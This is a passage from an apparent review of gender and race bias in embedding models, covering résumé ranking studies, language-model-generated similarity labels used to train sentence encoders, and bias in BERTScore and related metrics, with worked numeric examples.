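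Kitahara and Yamaguchi applied the association test to two recent embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. Their target lists were 40 invented job advertisements. Half used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". The attribute lists were the eight male and eight female words from the 2017 research. The competitive advertisements lay closer to the male words in every comparison:

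| | Job titles | Full descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-embedding | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-embedding | 1.45 | 1.45 |

These effect sizes are large for a scale that ends at 2, so the association has not disappeared from newer models. But the researchers wrote the advertisements using words that earlier research had identified as masculine or feminine, and they divided the job titles the same way, with "Regional Director" in one group and "Patient Care Coordinator" in the other. Ordinary advertisements would probably differ less. The test also involved no applicants, so it doesn't show that a woman's résumé would match a competitive advertisement less well than a man's. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe it as indirect evidence.

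### How much a name can change a score

Names can also affect similarity scores when they are irrelevant to the comparison. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) compared three very short stories. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. The second rewords that story and calls the man Jelani. In the third, Alejandro tracks the injured bird and eats it. Thirteen of 14 embedding models rated the two Alejandro stories as more alike than the two about feeding the bird. Google's Gemini model was the exception, but its scores were close, at 0.864 for the two stories with the same plot and 0.848 for the two with the same name.

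The name may not explain all of this. The two Alejandro stories also share the phrase "the injured bird" and the word "food", while the Jelani story uses synonyms. Manchanda and Shivaswamy avoided this problem in a larger experiment. They made 20 copies of each film summary and changed only the names of people and countries. If names had no effect, the copies would have a cosine similarity of 1. The average similarity ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the model.

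This is sensitivity to names in general, not yet a race or gender gap. Similarity also fell when the researchers changed only people's names and took all the new names from one country. A gap between groups would require one group's names to raise or lower scores more consistently than another's.

### Résumés ranked by cosine similarity

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) looked for such a gap in a simulation of hiring, using 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They added a name to the top of each résumé and left the rest unchanged. The first name was associated with Black women, Black men, White women or White men, and the surname was always Williams.

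Three embedding models, all built on the language model Mistral-7B, then scored every résumé against the job descriptions. For each description, the researchers selected the 10% of résumés with the highest cosine similarity. The groups were equal in size, so if names had no effect, about the same number of résumés would have been selected from each. The researchers ran a statistical test for departures from equal selection in each of the nine occupations with each of the three models, for a total of 27 tests per comparison.

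| Groups compared | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men and women | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |

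The race and gender results can't simply be added together. Men's names did better overall, yet Black men did worst, losing to White men in every test and to Black women in two thirds of them. An audit that compared only men with women would have missed this. The percentages count significant tests, not applicants, so the 85.1% doesn't mean that White applicants were selected 85% of the time. (The race figures in the first row don't correspond to whole numbers of tests out of 27, which makes them harder to interpret.)

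The result depends heavily on how common the names are. To imitate the American population, Wilson and Caliskan had chosen White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. When they used equally frequent names instead, the result reversed, and the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. This suggests that the first result arose at least partly because the models gave higher scores to more common names. If Black applicants' names really are rarer, the models would still put those applicants at a disadvantage, but we couldn't conclude that race itself was the reason.

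Names had more influence in shorter documents. When the documents contained only a name and a job title, the share of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 63% to 85.2%, and all of the increase came from tests that favoured women.

### Later tests of résumé matching

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated part of this experiment with four other embedding models, from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral. They used 1,700 résumés and 100 names for each of the same four groups. All four models selected some groups more often than others, but they favoured different groups. White women were selected most often for 48% of job advertisements with Cohere's model, and White men for 73% with Mistral's. Black men did badly with Cohere's model too, and were selected most often for only 4% of advertisements.

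When the researchers tested each job advertisement separately, they found significant differences in selection in 3.7% of tests on average. When they pooled the advertisements for each occupation, the figure was 30.7%. They attribute the rise mainly to the larger samples, which make small differences easier to detect. The percentages in Wilson and Caliskan's research also depend on sample size, which limits their use as a measure of how large a bias is.

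Seshadri and colleagues also found that changing the name on a top-five résumé to suggest another race or gender pushed it out of the top five 46% of the time on average. But changing a name to another from the same group had a similar effect, and with Mistral's model, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of résumés from the top five. Much of the effect therefore comes from general instability in the rankings. The direction of the change also mattered for Mistral's model, which dropped 63% of top-five résumés after a change from a man's name to a woman's and 28% after the opposite change.

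Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, made masculine and feminine versions of freelancers' profiles, without names, in five languages and ranked them with 11 embedding models. In English, where only a few pronouns changed, switching the gender moved a profile by less than half a place on average. Rankings moved much more in French, Spanish and German, which mark gender in many more words. With one version of the E5 model, French profiles moved by 525 places on average, nearly always in favour of the masculine version, although most of these moves were far below the ranks a recruiter would read. The Arctic Embed (v2) model matched profiles to project descriptions best and barely favoured either gender in French, so a company that chooses its model carefully can avoid much of this bias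 without losing accuracy.

Language models prompted with questions about applicants have produced different results from embedding models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 of them on yes-or-no hiring decisions, and only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White and male applicants. Claude 3 Haiku's yes rate was 5.8 percentage points higher for women than for men. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless ones and found that some models rated résumés lower when they had a name, male or female, while others rated them higher. A gap in one model's embeddings is therefore a poor predictor of another model's ratings.

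### Do association tests predict unequal treatment?

Association tests are quick to run, but they may not be able to replace experiments like these. Critics object that the results depend on the choice of words. In the worked example, replacing "home" with "relatives" (with an invented s of 0.08) would lower the effect size from 1.25 to 0.87, even though the embeddings haven't changed. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) decided against using the test on models for hiring, partly because short word lists are not much like résumés. Grammar can also distort the results. Klein and colleagues cite research on German in which feminine job titles lay closer to female words, even for jobs that men and women do equally often, because the titles have feminine endings.

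One reply is to use several longer word lists. Bailey and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with several sets of words, although its size fell from 0.47 to 0.19. Their result is therefore unlikely to come from a lucky choice of words, but the variation means that no single effect size can represent a model's bias.

The objection that association tests predict unequal treatment poorly is harder to answer. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between test results and unequal treatment, while Katô and Miyao found one in some settings after matching the words used in both measurements. Seshadri and colleagues, including Goldfarb-Tarrant, argue that researchers should test systems on realistic tasks or use a measure known to predict real outcomes.

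The hiring research gives the critics more support. Engineering was one of only three occupations in which any of Wilson and Caliskan's models favoured women's names, although women make up only 15.4% of American workers in the field. If employment stereotypes explained the rankings, women's names should have done worst there and best in human resources, where 76.5% of workers are women. In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's study, job titles alone produced effect sizes above 1.4 in the association test, but when chat models were given only the titles, their recommendations for women did not differ significantly between the two kinds of job. The comparison is weak because different models produced the embeddings, but it is a reason not to assume that a high effect size predicts biased recommendations.

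The applications that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues built learned from additional data, which could strengthen or weaken a bias in the embeddings. Similarity labels skip that step when the cosine itself is the label, so any gap in cosines carries over directly to the labels. But a dataset may contain few of the words in an association test, so it is more informative to take items from the dataset, change the name or pronoun and compare the scores.

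### Match scores as training labels

An employer could train its own hiring model on stored match scores. Suppose two résumés are identical except for the names, and they score 0.612 and 0.598. A model trained to reproduce the scores would learn that difference of 0.014. If the employer instead labels résumés above 0.60 as suitable and the rest as unsuitable, the two résumés get opposite labels.

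Training would average out some of the name effect. A student that minimizes squared error learns the average label for each kind of résumé it can distinguish. If one woman's name raises the score and another's lowers it, these effects largely cancel in the average for women, but a consistent difference between women and men remains. The student could also learn a separate adjustment for each name it sees often enough.

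Hiding names from the student would not necessarily solve the problem if the labelling model had seen them, because other words can reveal an applicant's gender. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) used a dataset of artificial CVs that included a second version of each short biography without names, pronouns and titles. A classifier that used the remaining text and other details from the CV still identified gender correctly 75% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

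The same researchers showed that a student model can learn the bias in its labels. Each of the 24,000 CVs in the dataset came with two suitability scores, one fair and one that the dataset's makers had deliberately biased by gender. The researchers trained models on the biased score, then checked how many of the 100 best applicants, according to the fair score, appeared in each model's top 100. The models found 90% to 98% of the men but only 35% to 47% of the women. With gender words removed from the biographies, the models found 61% to 71% of the women. Because the bias in these labels was deliberate, the experiment does not measure how much bias real embedding scores would pass on.

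*ConFit v2* (2025), a paper on matching résumés to jobs, tested the effect of putting applicants' gender back into the training data. This widened the gender gap in the rankings by about 10%, or about 6% with an improved training method. Only around 15% of the résumés included gender, so a model can learn to use it even when most of its examples don't mention it.

Yadav came closer to testing embeddings as labels. She compared two ways of fine-tuning E5, an embedding model that can match résumés to jobs. The first trained the model to tell relevant document pairs from irrelevant ones. The second trained it to reproduce targets that an E5 model had generated. To measure bias, she calculated the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies within each profession. It was 0.78 for the original model, 0.76 after the first kind of training and 0.60 after the second. She interprets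 the drop as an increase in gender bias.

That interpretation is doubtful. The average also falls if training spreads all biographies further apart, whatever their gender. When Yadav adjusted for changes in the overall arrangement of the embeddings, the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed. A second test, on stereotyped sentences about professions, suggested more bias, but only by about 0.01 in cosine similarity. The smaller student also started from the same model that served as its teacher, so copying the teacher perfectly would not have changed its bias. Any increase must have come from something else in the training. Yadav did not measure whether the students ranked men and women differently.

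Jouanneau and colleagues did store match scores and train a hiring model on them, but the scores were ratings from a language model, not cosines. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite rated 4,019 invented freelancer profiles against 400 search queries and project descriptions, producing about 1.6 million labels. In a check of 80 pairs, the ratings agreed with three human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The researchers fine-tuned Arctic Embed on the labels and tested it on records from a real hiring platform. Its ranking score rose from 0.42 to 0.54, compared with 0.57 for a version trained on the platform's own data, so companies have a reason to use labels like these. The paper's fairness results are for the 11 off-the-shelf models, so they don't show whether training on the labels changed how the model ranked men and women. The researchers warn that the labels may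 not be neutral.

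## Language-model ratings as targets for sentence encoders

Researchers also use language models to label ordinary sentences rather than résumés or job descriptions. Graded labels, which show that one pair of sentences is closer in meaning than another, can teach a sentence encoder more than labels that only mark pairs as matches or mismatches. People have produced too few graded labels to train on. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings from AI Feedback*, therefore used GPT-3 to generate the labels and most of the sentence pairs. Their method, CLAIF, trains the encoder to reproduce the language model's exact rating for each pair.

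### From masked sentences to ratings

CLAIF starts with single sentences from the STS Benchmark, a standard collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. A program hides some of the words in a sentence such as "a man is playing a flute", and GPT-3 writes a new sentence around the words that remain. The researchers used nine settings, hiding from 0% to 80% of the words, so the new sentences range from near-copies of the original to ones only loosely related to it. GPT-3 then rates how similar each new sentence is to its original, from 0 (completely different meanings) to 1 (exactly the same meaning).

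Each original also gets two random partners with an automatic label of 0. The dataset has 113,773 pairs, which is exactly 11 for each of 10,343 originals. If each original does have 11 pairs, GPT-3 rated about 82% of the pairs, and the rest are automatic zeros.

Bias could enter when GPT-3 writes the sentences as well as when it rates them. If the program hides the word "man" in a sentence about a man playing the flute, GPT-3 has to fill in the player. If it usually filled in a woman for the flute and a man for the drums, the dataset would contain few sentences that go against the stereotype, even if the ratings were fair.

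Four experts checked 100 of the pairs. They judged 92% of the new sentences fluent and 90% of the ratings consistent with the meaning. To help them, the researchers had GPT-3 explain each rating, which may have made the experts more likely to agree. The check also wasn't designed to find score gaps. An expert who accepts 0.80 as a reasonable rating for a pair would probably accept 0.70 as well, so finding a gap between the two versions of a counterfactual pair would require comparing their ratings directly.

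A BERT model trained on the labels reached an average correlation of 0.796 with human ratings on seven test collections, compared with 0.785 for the best earlier method that used no labelled data. With 1.2 million training pairs, the average rose to 0.824.

### What squared error does with a biased rating

CLAIF trains the encoder to make the cosine similarity of each pair equal to GPT-3's rating. The loss is the average squared error,

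loss = (1/N) Σ [cos(hᵢ, hᵢ′) − yᵢ]²,

where hᵢ and hᵢ′ are the embeddings of the two sentences in pair i, yᵢ is the rating and N is the number of pairs in the batch.

To see what this loss does with errors in the ratings, imagine that GPT-3 rates the same pair many times and gives slightly different answers. If the encoder's score for the pair is c and the average rating is ȳ, then

average of (c − y)² = (c − ȳ)² + variance of the ratings.

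The encoder cannot change the variance, so the loss is lowest when c = ȳ. The ideal encoder therefore gives each pair its average label.

Each rating can be split into three parts:

y = m + b + e.

Here m is the rating a fair judge would give, b is a systematic error that recurs whenever GPT-3 rates this kind of pair, and e is a random error that averages zero. Averaging n ratings shrinks the random error in proportion to 1/√n. If the random error in a single rating is typically 0.1, it is typically 0.005 in the average of 400 ratings. The systematic error stays the same size, so the encoder's score approaches m + b as the number of ratings grows.

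In practice, GPT-3 rates each pair once. The encoder averages ratings across pairs it treats alike, such as the many pairs in which one sentence describes a surgeon doing something and the other says "she".

Suppose the reference sentence is "A surgeon is leaving the operating room". GPT-3 rates it 0.80 against "He is leaving the operating room" and 0.70 against "She is leaving the operating room". The reference doesn't give the surgeon's gender, so a fair judge would rate both pairs the same, say 0.80. Three possible encoders would have these losses:

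| Encoder's scores for "he" and "she" | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.0025 |
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.0050 |

The fair encoder has the highest loss of the three. An engineer who picked the encoder with the lowest error on additional GPT-3 ratings would choose the one with the full gender gap.

A larger dataset also makes the gap easier to learn. If each rating has a random error of 0.1, the difference between one "he" rating and one "she" rating has a random error of about 0.14, which could easily hide a gap of 0.10. Averaging over 400 such comparisons reduces the error to 0.007, which is far smaller than the gap.

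### Limits of the derivation

This argument assumes that the encoder can give each pair any score. A small encoder might not distinguish the two surgeon sentences and would then give both 0.75. This limitation is unlikely to keep the labels' bias out of encoders as large as BERT, since in the walking-nurse tests they responded to the difference between "man" and "woman".

Geometry also restricts the scores. A cosine of 0.80 corresponds to an angle of 36.9° and a cosine of 0.70 to 45.6°. To produce both, the encoder has to place the "he" and "she" sentences at least 8.7° apart, so the cosine similarity between them can't exceed 0.988. If another label in the dataset rated those two sentences 1, the encoder couldn't satisfy all three labels, and the best compromise would have a smaller gap between the first two scores. In CLAIF, such a label could arise only if GPT-3 happened to change nothing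 but the pronoun when it rewrote a sentence.

The most important limit is that CLAIF labels only a tiny fraction of the possible sentence pairs, since the 10,343 originals alone form more than 53 million. The loss doesn't determine the encoder's scores for unlabeled pairs, so a gap the encoder learned from sentences about surgeons might or might not extend to pilots and judges. The encoder also starts with associations from BERT's own training, which the new labels may not fully replace. The derivation therefore predicts the scores for pairs like those in the dataset, but only an experiment can show the scores for other pairs.

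Cheng and colleagues ran no such experiment. Their limitations section mentions the cost of GPT-3 and the possible effect of different prompts, but not social bias.

### The rating as a weight

The same researchers tried a second way of using the ratings, in combination with human labels. They took 275,601 triplets from datasets about logical inference. Each contains a sentence, a second sentence that follows from it and a third that contradicts it. Ordinary contrastive learning treats every sentence that follows from another as an equally good match. The researchers instead multiplied each pair's term in the loss by GPT-3's rating y:

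term = −y · log [ e^(cos(h, h⁺)/τ) / Σ (e^(cos(h, hⱼ⁺)/τ) + e^(cos(h, hⱼ⁻)/τ)) ].

Here h⁺ is the embedding of the matching sentence, and the sum covers all matching and contradicting sentences in the batch. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes high similarities from low ones. The fraction approaches 1 as the encoder moves the matching pair together and the other sentences away.

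Multiplying the term by the label y also multiplies its gradient, which is its pull on the embeddings, by y. All else equal, a label of 0.6 pulls a pair together two-thirds as hard as a label of 0.9. If the surgeon sentence with "he" were rated 0.80 and the one with "she" 0.70, the "she" pair would be pulled together seven-eighths as hard as the "he" pair.

When the rating multiplies a pair's loss, its effect on the finished encoder is harder to predict than with squared error. Multiplying a function by a positive number doesn't move its lowest point, so if an encoder learned from one pair alone, a lower rating would slow training without changing the final result. Ratings affect the result because all the pairs share the encoder's parameters. When two pairs pull a parameter in opposite directions, the one with the higher rating has more influence. A gap of 0.10 in the ratings might therefore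 become a much smaller gap in the cosines, or none. People decided which sentences match, so a low rating can't turn a match into a mismatch.

Weighting by GPT-3's ratings improved the average correlation with human judgments by only 0.003 to 0.005, depending on the encoder. Engineers who suspected bias in the ratings could leave them out of this version with little drop in that correlation.

### Averaging two models with a person

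Newer work has combined ratings from several sources. For the *C-STS* dataset, people rated how similar two sentences are in a named aspect, on a scale from 1 to 5. Tu and colleagues found these human labels faulty. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) used language models to correct all 14,176 items with a published human rating.

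GPT-4o first reworded unclear aspects. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then each rated every item and gave a reason, after seeing five examples with human-written explanations. The new label is the average of the original human rating and the two model ratings, rounded to the nearest whole number.

Training a student model on the new data instead of the original data raised its correlation with careful human ratings from 0.685 to 0.739. Rewording the aspects in the training and test items without changing the ratings gave only 0.694, so most of the improvement came from the new ratings. In a manual check of 300 items, the researchers found that 23% of the original human ratings were inaccurate, about a third of them seriously. Nine percent of the new labels differed slightly from what a person would give.

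The researchers also had Claude rate 100 items five times. Its agreement with itself was 0.865, where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the random error e is small, but it gives no information about b, because a model that marked down every sentence about a woman by the same amount could still agree with itself perfectly.

Averaging protects against a bias in one model better than against a bias that both share. Suppose all three raters would give a pair a 4 when a sentence says "he", and one or both models give it a 3 when the sentence says "she":

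| Version of the pair | Human | GPT-4o | Claude | Average | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4 |
| "She", one model lower | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.67 | 4 |
| "She", both models lower | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 | 3 |

Rounding removes the shift in one model. The shared shift lowered the average by only two-thirds of a point, but rounding makes it a full point.

Whether a drop in ratings changes the rounded label depends on where the average starts. If the average is 3.67, a one-point drop by one model lowers it to 3.33 and the label from 4 to 3. If the average is 3.33, a one-point drop by both models lowers it to 2.67, and the label stays at 3. Averages of three whole numbers end in .00, .33 or .67. If these endings were equally common, a one-point drop by one model would change a third of the labels by a full point, and the same drop by both would change two-thirds. Rounding would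 then leave the average bias in the dataset unchanged but concentrate it in fewer items.

It isn't known whether GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings shift in the same direction on such pairs. In the résumé experiments, embedding models from different companies favoured different groups, so two models may not share a bias.

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala acknowledge that language models could introduce age and gender biases into the labels. They say they did not test for this and urge others to do so before using the resulting models. Their dataset suits such a test because the named aspect often determines whether gender should count. Gender should count for "the fact that they're both girls", one of the original aspects, but not for "the number of people".

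### Do the ratings change with the pronoun?

Two literature searches found no published test of whether a prompted language model changes its similarity ratings when someone swaps the names or pronouns. *Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, illustrates the risk with invented sentences about a nurse.

Published swap tests examine models trained to score similarity. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) uses a version of the walking-nurse test built from 276 sentences in the STS Benchmark, and measures the size of the gap but not its direction. The same sentences would also work for testing a prompted model. CLAIF's original sentences come from the benchmark's training split, so testing GPT-3 on them would have been directly relevant to CLAIF's labels.

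Sivakumar and colleagues asked language models which of two workers a pronoun referred to. Switching the pronoun changed how often Llama 3 70B chose a given occupation by an average of 17.1 percentage points when the sentence allowed either answer, and by 2.7 points when the grammar allowed only one. A similarity rating for "a surgeon" and "she" resembles the ambiguous case, because the text doesn't settle whether they are the same person. The researchers also tried several prompts designed to reduce bias, but none worked consistently across models and tasks. Telling a labelling model to ignore gender might therefore not be enough to correct it.

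Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, found no such effect when 14 models rated how likeable people seemed. They wrote six profiles of employees, then changed the names and pronouns to those of the other gender. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.22 for the original profiles and 4.21 for the swapped ones.

That comparison could easily miss a consistent preference. The original set was balanced between men and women, so the swapped set was balanced too. If the models had rated every woman 0.2 points higher, both averages would have risen by 0.1 and the difference between them would not have changed. A separate test avoided this problem by changing only the pronouns for a person called Alex Wilson. It also found no significant effect, but it used only one profile.

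Irrelevant details can influence a model's judgments, even when examples show that they don't matter. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which of two simulated patients should get priority. Some of the numbers in each description differed between two hidden groups but were unrelated to the patient's risk. Wu and Xiao gave the models 80 examples with the correct risk scores, enough for a standard statistical method to learn to ignore those numbers. Changing the numbers to the other group's values still moved the models' choices by 21 to 29 percentage points.

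The effect was much weaker for categories without a natural order. When Wu and Xiao changed the type of insurer and the source of admission in real hospital records, Claude's choices moved by only about 0.2 points. Names and pronouns have no natural order either, so the large effect for numbers may not apply to them. The size of b in similarity ratings is still unknown, but an engineer could measure it for a particular labelling model by testing the model's labels before training.

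### Model-made pairs in current embedding models

The question matters in practice because companies now use language models to produce very large amounts of training data for embedding models. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of embedding models from Alibaba. The company's language model Qwen3-32B wrote about 150 million text pairs for the first stage of training. The second stage used about 12 million of those pairs and about 7 million labelled pairs from existing datasets, so the language model wrote roughly 63% of the data for that stage.

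To produce a search query, Qwen3-32B reads a passage and a list of five characters, chooses the character most likely to be interested in the passage, and writes a question from that character's point of view. This varies the queries, but it also requires the model to judge which kinds of people care about which topics. If the model usually matched passages about engines with male characters and passages about childcare with female ones, the wording of the queries could teach the encoder those associations.

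The second stage uses the 12 million pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. As with the résumé cut-off, a small difference in score could determine whether a pair stayed in the data. The report gives no pass rates for different groups.

Model-written data raised the smallest Qwen3 model's average score on a multilingual benchmark from 61.2 to 64.3. Zhang, Li and colleagues evaluated their models on 216 tasks, none of which tested for social bias. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found gender associations in a Qwen3 embedding model, but their test can't show whether these came from the model-written pairs, the other datasets or the language model that the encoder started from.

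In *Gemini Embedding*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Google used Gemini to prepare training data for an embedding model. Gemini wrote search queries, discarded unrealistic ones and removed examples from human-labelled datasets when it classified the labels as wrong. Filtering one set of datasets this way raised average accuracy across 18 languages from 59.8 to 63.7.

Gemini also helped to choose hard negatives, passages that resemble a correct answer but don't answer the query. An early version of the encoder found the passages nearest to each query, Gemini scored them, and the one with the lowest score became the negative. Only the order of the scores matters, so a difference too small to notice in a rating can have a large effect on the training data. Suppose a query asks for an experienced heart surgeon, and two equally suitable profiles are among the nearest passages. If Gemini scored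 the woman's profile 0.01 lower than the man's and every other passage higher, hers would become the negative, and training would push it away from the query.

Lee and colleagues suggest that control over what Gemini writes raises "the possibility of reducing bias compared to real data". That is reasonable, since engineers could ask for equal numbers of male and female surgeons. But the main text of their report includes no test of whether this control reduced bias. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026) introduces Google's successor model, which is for text, images, video and audio.

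The practice has continued in 2026. IBM's *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026) lists synthetic passages in 18 languages and queries written by the language model gpt-oss-120b among its training data, and IBM also used distillation. In October, *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026) presented SYNTRA, a system in which the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B determines which documents are relevant to a query.

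SYNTRA's developers compared those decisions with the votes of seven people on 150 pairs. The model agreed with the people on 91.3% of pairs about whether a document was relevant, and on 68.7% when it also had to separate hard negatives from easy ones. This is good evidence that the labels are useful but weak evidence about social bias, because 50 of the pairs concerned database queries and 50 concerned mathematical theorems, where race or gender would rarely come up.

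### What a student keeps

Distillation could preserve, shrink or amplify a bias in the labels. Training with squared error preserves a gap between groups if the student's input includes whatever caused it, and shrinks the gap if the student has less information than the labelling model. Suppose engineers hide names and pronouns from the student, but the remaining words indicate the correct gender 75% of the time, as they did for the artificial CVs described earlier. With equal numbers of men and women, and labels of 0.80 for men and 0.70 for women, the student would learn a gap of 0.025 on average, instead of 0.10. Using thresholds or rankings, for example to choose hard negatives, can amplify a gap.

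Two experiments described earlier show that models can learn bias from their training and amplify it. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys's models learned the gender bias in their suitability scores, and the students in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* often relied on misleading correlations more than their teachers did. Neither experiment used similarity ratings from a language model, so their results don't show how large the effect would be for an encoder such as CLAIF's.

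Steed and colleagues studied a related question, how much a model's bias depends on its starting point and how much on the data used to fine-tune it. Under what they called the bias transfer hypothesis, stereotypes from early training carry over into later tasks. They debiased some copies of the language model RoBERTa before fine-tuning, as described earlier. They added random noise to other copies, and in others they replaced all the parameters with random numbers, which erased everything RoBERTa had learned. They then trained the copies on more than 400,000 biographies to recognise people's occupations.

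Even the copies that started from random numbers had much the same gender gaps across occupations as the original. A 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was associated with a 6.5% increase in the recognition rate for women relative to men. Reducing RoBERTa's initial bias by as much as the debiasing method reduced it for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

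RoBERTa's bias before fine-tuning mattered more in a second task, detecting toxic comments. A large increase in the model's negative associations with a group went with a 3.7% increase in false alarms about harmless comments that mentioned the group. A 10% increase in toxic mentions of the group in the fine-tuning data went with a 6.3% increase in these false alarms.

In these experiments, the occupation labels came from the biographies and the comment labels came from people, so debiasing RoBERTa could not have changed them. When a language model writes the labels, its bias enters the fine-tuning data, which had the greater influence there. The results therefore do not show that bias in language models does little harm after fine-tuning. They seem to be a reason to worry more about the labelling model and less about the model that the student starts from. This is an inference, because Steed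 and colleagues did not introduce errors into the labels themselves.

Their attempts to repair the fine-tuning data also suggest that simple corrections may fail. Balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation left the gaps almost unchanged. Deleting the names of social groups from the comments reduced bias only in models that had not been pretrained. RoBERTa could rate the word "gay" as toxic even if the fine-tuning data never mentioned it, presumably because of how people use the word online. Balancing the pronouns in a machine-labelled dataset would probably help even less if the biased ratings remained.

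Earlier work was more hopeful about correcting a model in advance. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that when researchers fine-tuned a language model to reduce bias, then trained it on a new task without further correction, the benefit could carry over. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their own results, because the correction was itself a form of fine-tuning and could overwrite some of what the model had learned before.

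If the effects of one round of fine-tuning can last through another, the order of training matters for embedding models too. Engineers who train first on millions of machine-labelled pairs and then on a smaller set of human labels can't assume that the second stage will remove a bias learned in the first.

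## BERTScore: unequal scores for sentences that differ only in identity words

Engineers usually choose between translation systems by scoring how similar each system's output is to a reference, a person's translation of the same text. Older metrics such as BLEU count the words and phrases that two texts share, so they often miss paraphrases. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second sentence means the same as the reference. BERTScore avoids this mistake by comparing embeddings.

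### How BERTScore compares two sentences

BERTScore splits the system's sentence, called the candidate, and the reference into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model such as BERT gives each token an embedding that depends on the rest of its sentence. BERTScore then finds each token's closest match in the other sentence by cosine similarity and combines two averages:

P = average of the best matches for the candidate's tokens,

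R = average of the best matches for the reference's tokens,

F = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the reference is "The clerk slept" and the candidates are "She slept" and "He slept", with these invented cosines:

| | the | clerk | slept |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| he | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| slept | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

For "She slept", P is (0.60 + 0.95)/2 = 0.775, R is (0.40 + 0.60 + 0.95)/3 = 0.65 and F is 0.71. For "He slept", F is 0.67. The scores differ only because "she" is closer to "clerk" than "he" is. In a longer sentence, one pronoun would affect the average less.

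Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and captioning systems. In one experiment, they made 10,000 artificial systems by mixing the output of real ones, repeatedly drew samples of 100, and checked whether the metric and human judges ranked the same system best. BERTScore matched the judges more often than existing metrics did, which is a good reason to use it. But a metric that usually identifies the best system can still score one pronoun higher than another when two systems are nearly equal.

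### The carpenter and the clerk

Sun and colleagues (2022), in *BERTScore is Unfair*, looked for such preferences. In one of their references, a carpenter makes a desk for a clerk "because the clerk needed a desk". One candidate replaces the second "the clerk" with "she", and the other replaces it with "he". The reference doesn't indicate the clerk's gender, but BERTScore gave the "she" version 70.14 and the "he" version 38.87. The other four model-based metrics in the study also scored the "she" version higher. For a reference about a satisfied chief who tipped a housekeeper, all five metrics gave a higher score to the version that used "he" for the chief.

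The metrics might be treating "he" as referring to the carpenter, which would change the meaning of the sentence. That would still be a stereotype, because "she" could refer to the carpenter just as easily.

The gap of 31 points looks enormous partly because of the scale. Sun and colleagues rescaled each raw score S to

100 · (S − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score),

using the lowest and highest scores that the metric gave in the dataset. The gap is therefore 31% of that range, and raw BERTScores tend to occupy a narrow range. If they ran from 0.94 to 0.98 in this dataset (invented figures), the raw gap would be about 0.013. Rescaling doesn't change which candidate wins, but it makes the points hard to compare across metrics or datasets.

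### Results for gender and race

Sun and colleagues compared five word-overlap metrics with five model-based ones on six attributes: race, gender, religion, physical appearance, age and socioeconomic status. The 396 sentence pairs for gender came from WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in different jobs. The 179 pairs for race and the pairs for the other attributes came from CrowS-Pairs, where one sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype and the other changes the group. To make neutral references, the researchers removed or replaced the words that identified the group, for example by shortening "old people" to "people".

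The bias score is the average absolute difference between the two candidates' rescaled scores, ignoring which one scored higher. These are the results for each metric's default version:

| Metric | Type | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word overlap | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| NIST | Word overlap | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE | Word overlap | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | Word overlap | 1.08 | 2.79 |
| chrF | Word overlap | 1.23 | 1.89 |
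| BERTScore | Model-based | 6.99 | 2.59 |
| PRISM | Model-based | 7.13 | 1.97 |
| BARTScore | Model-based | 9.47 | 1.67 |
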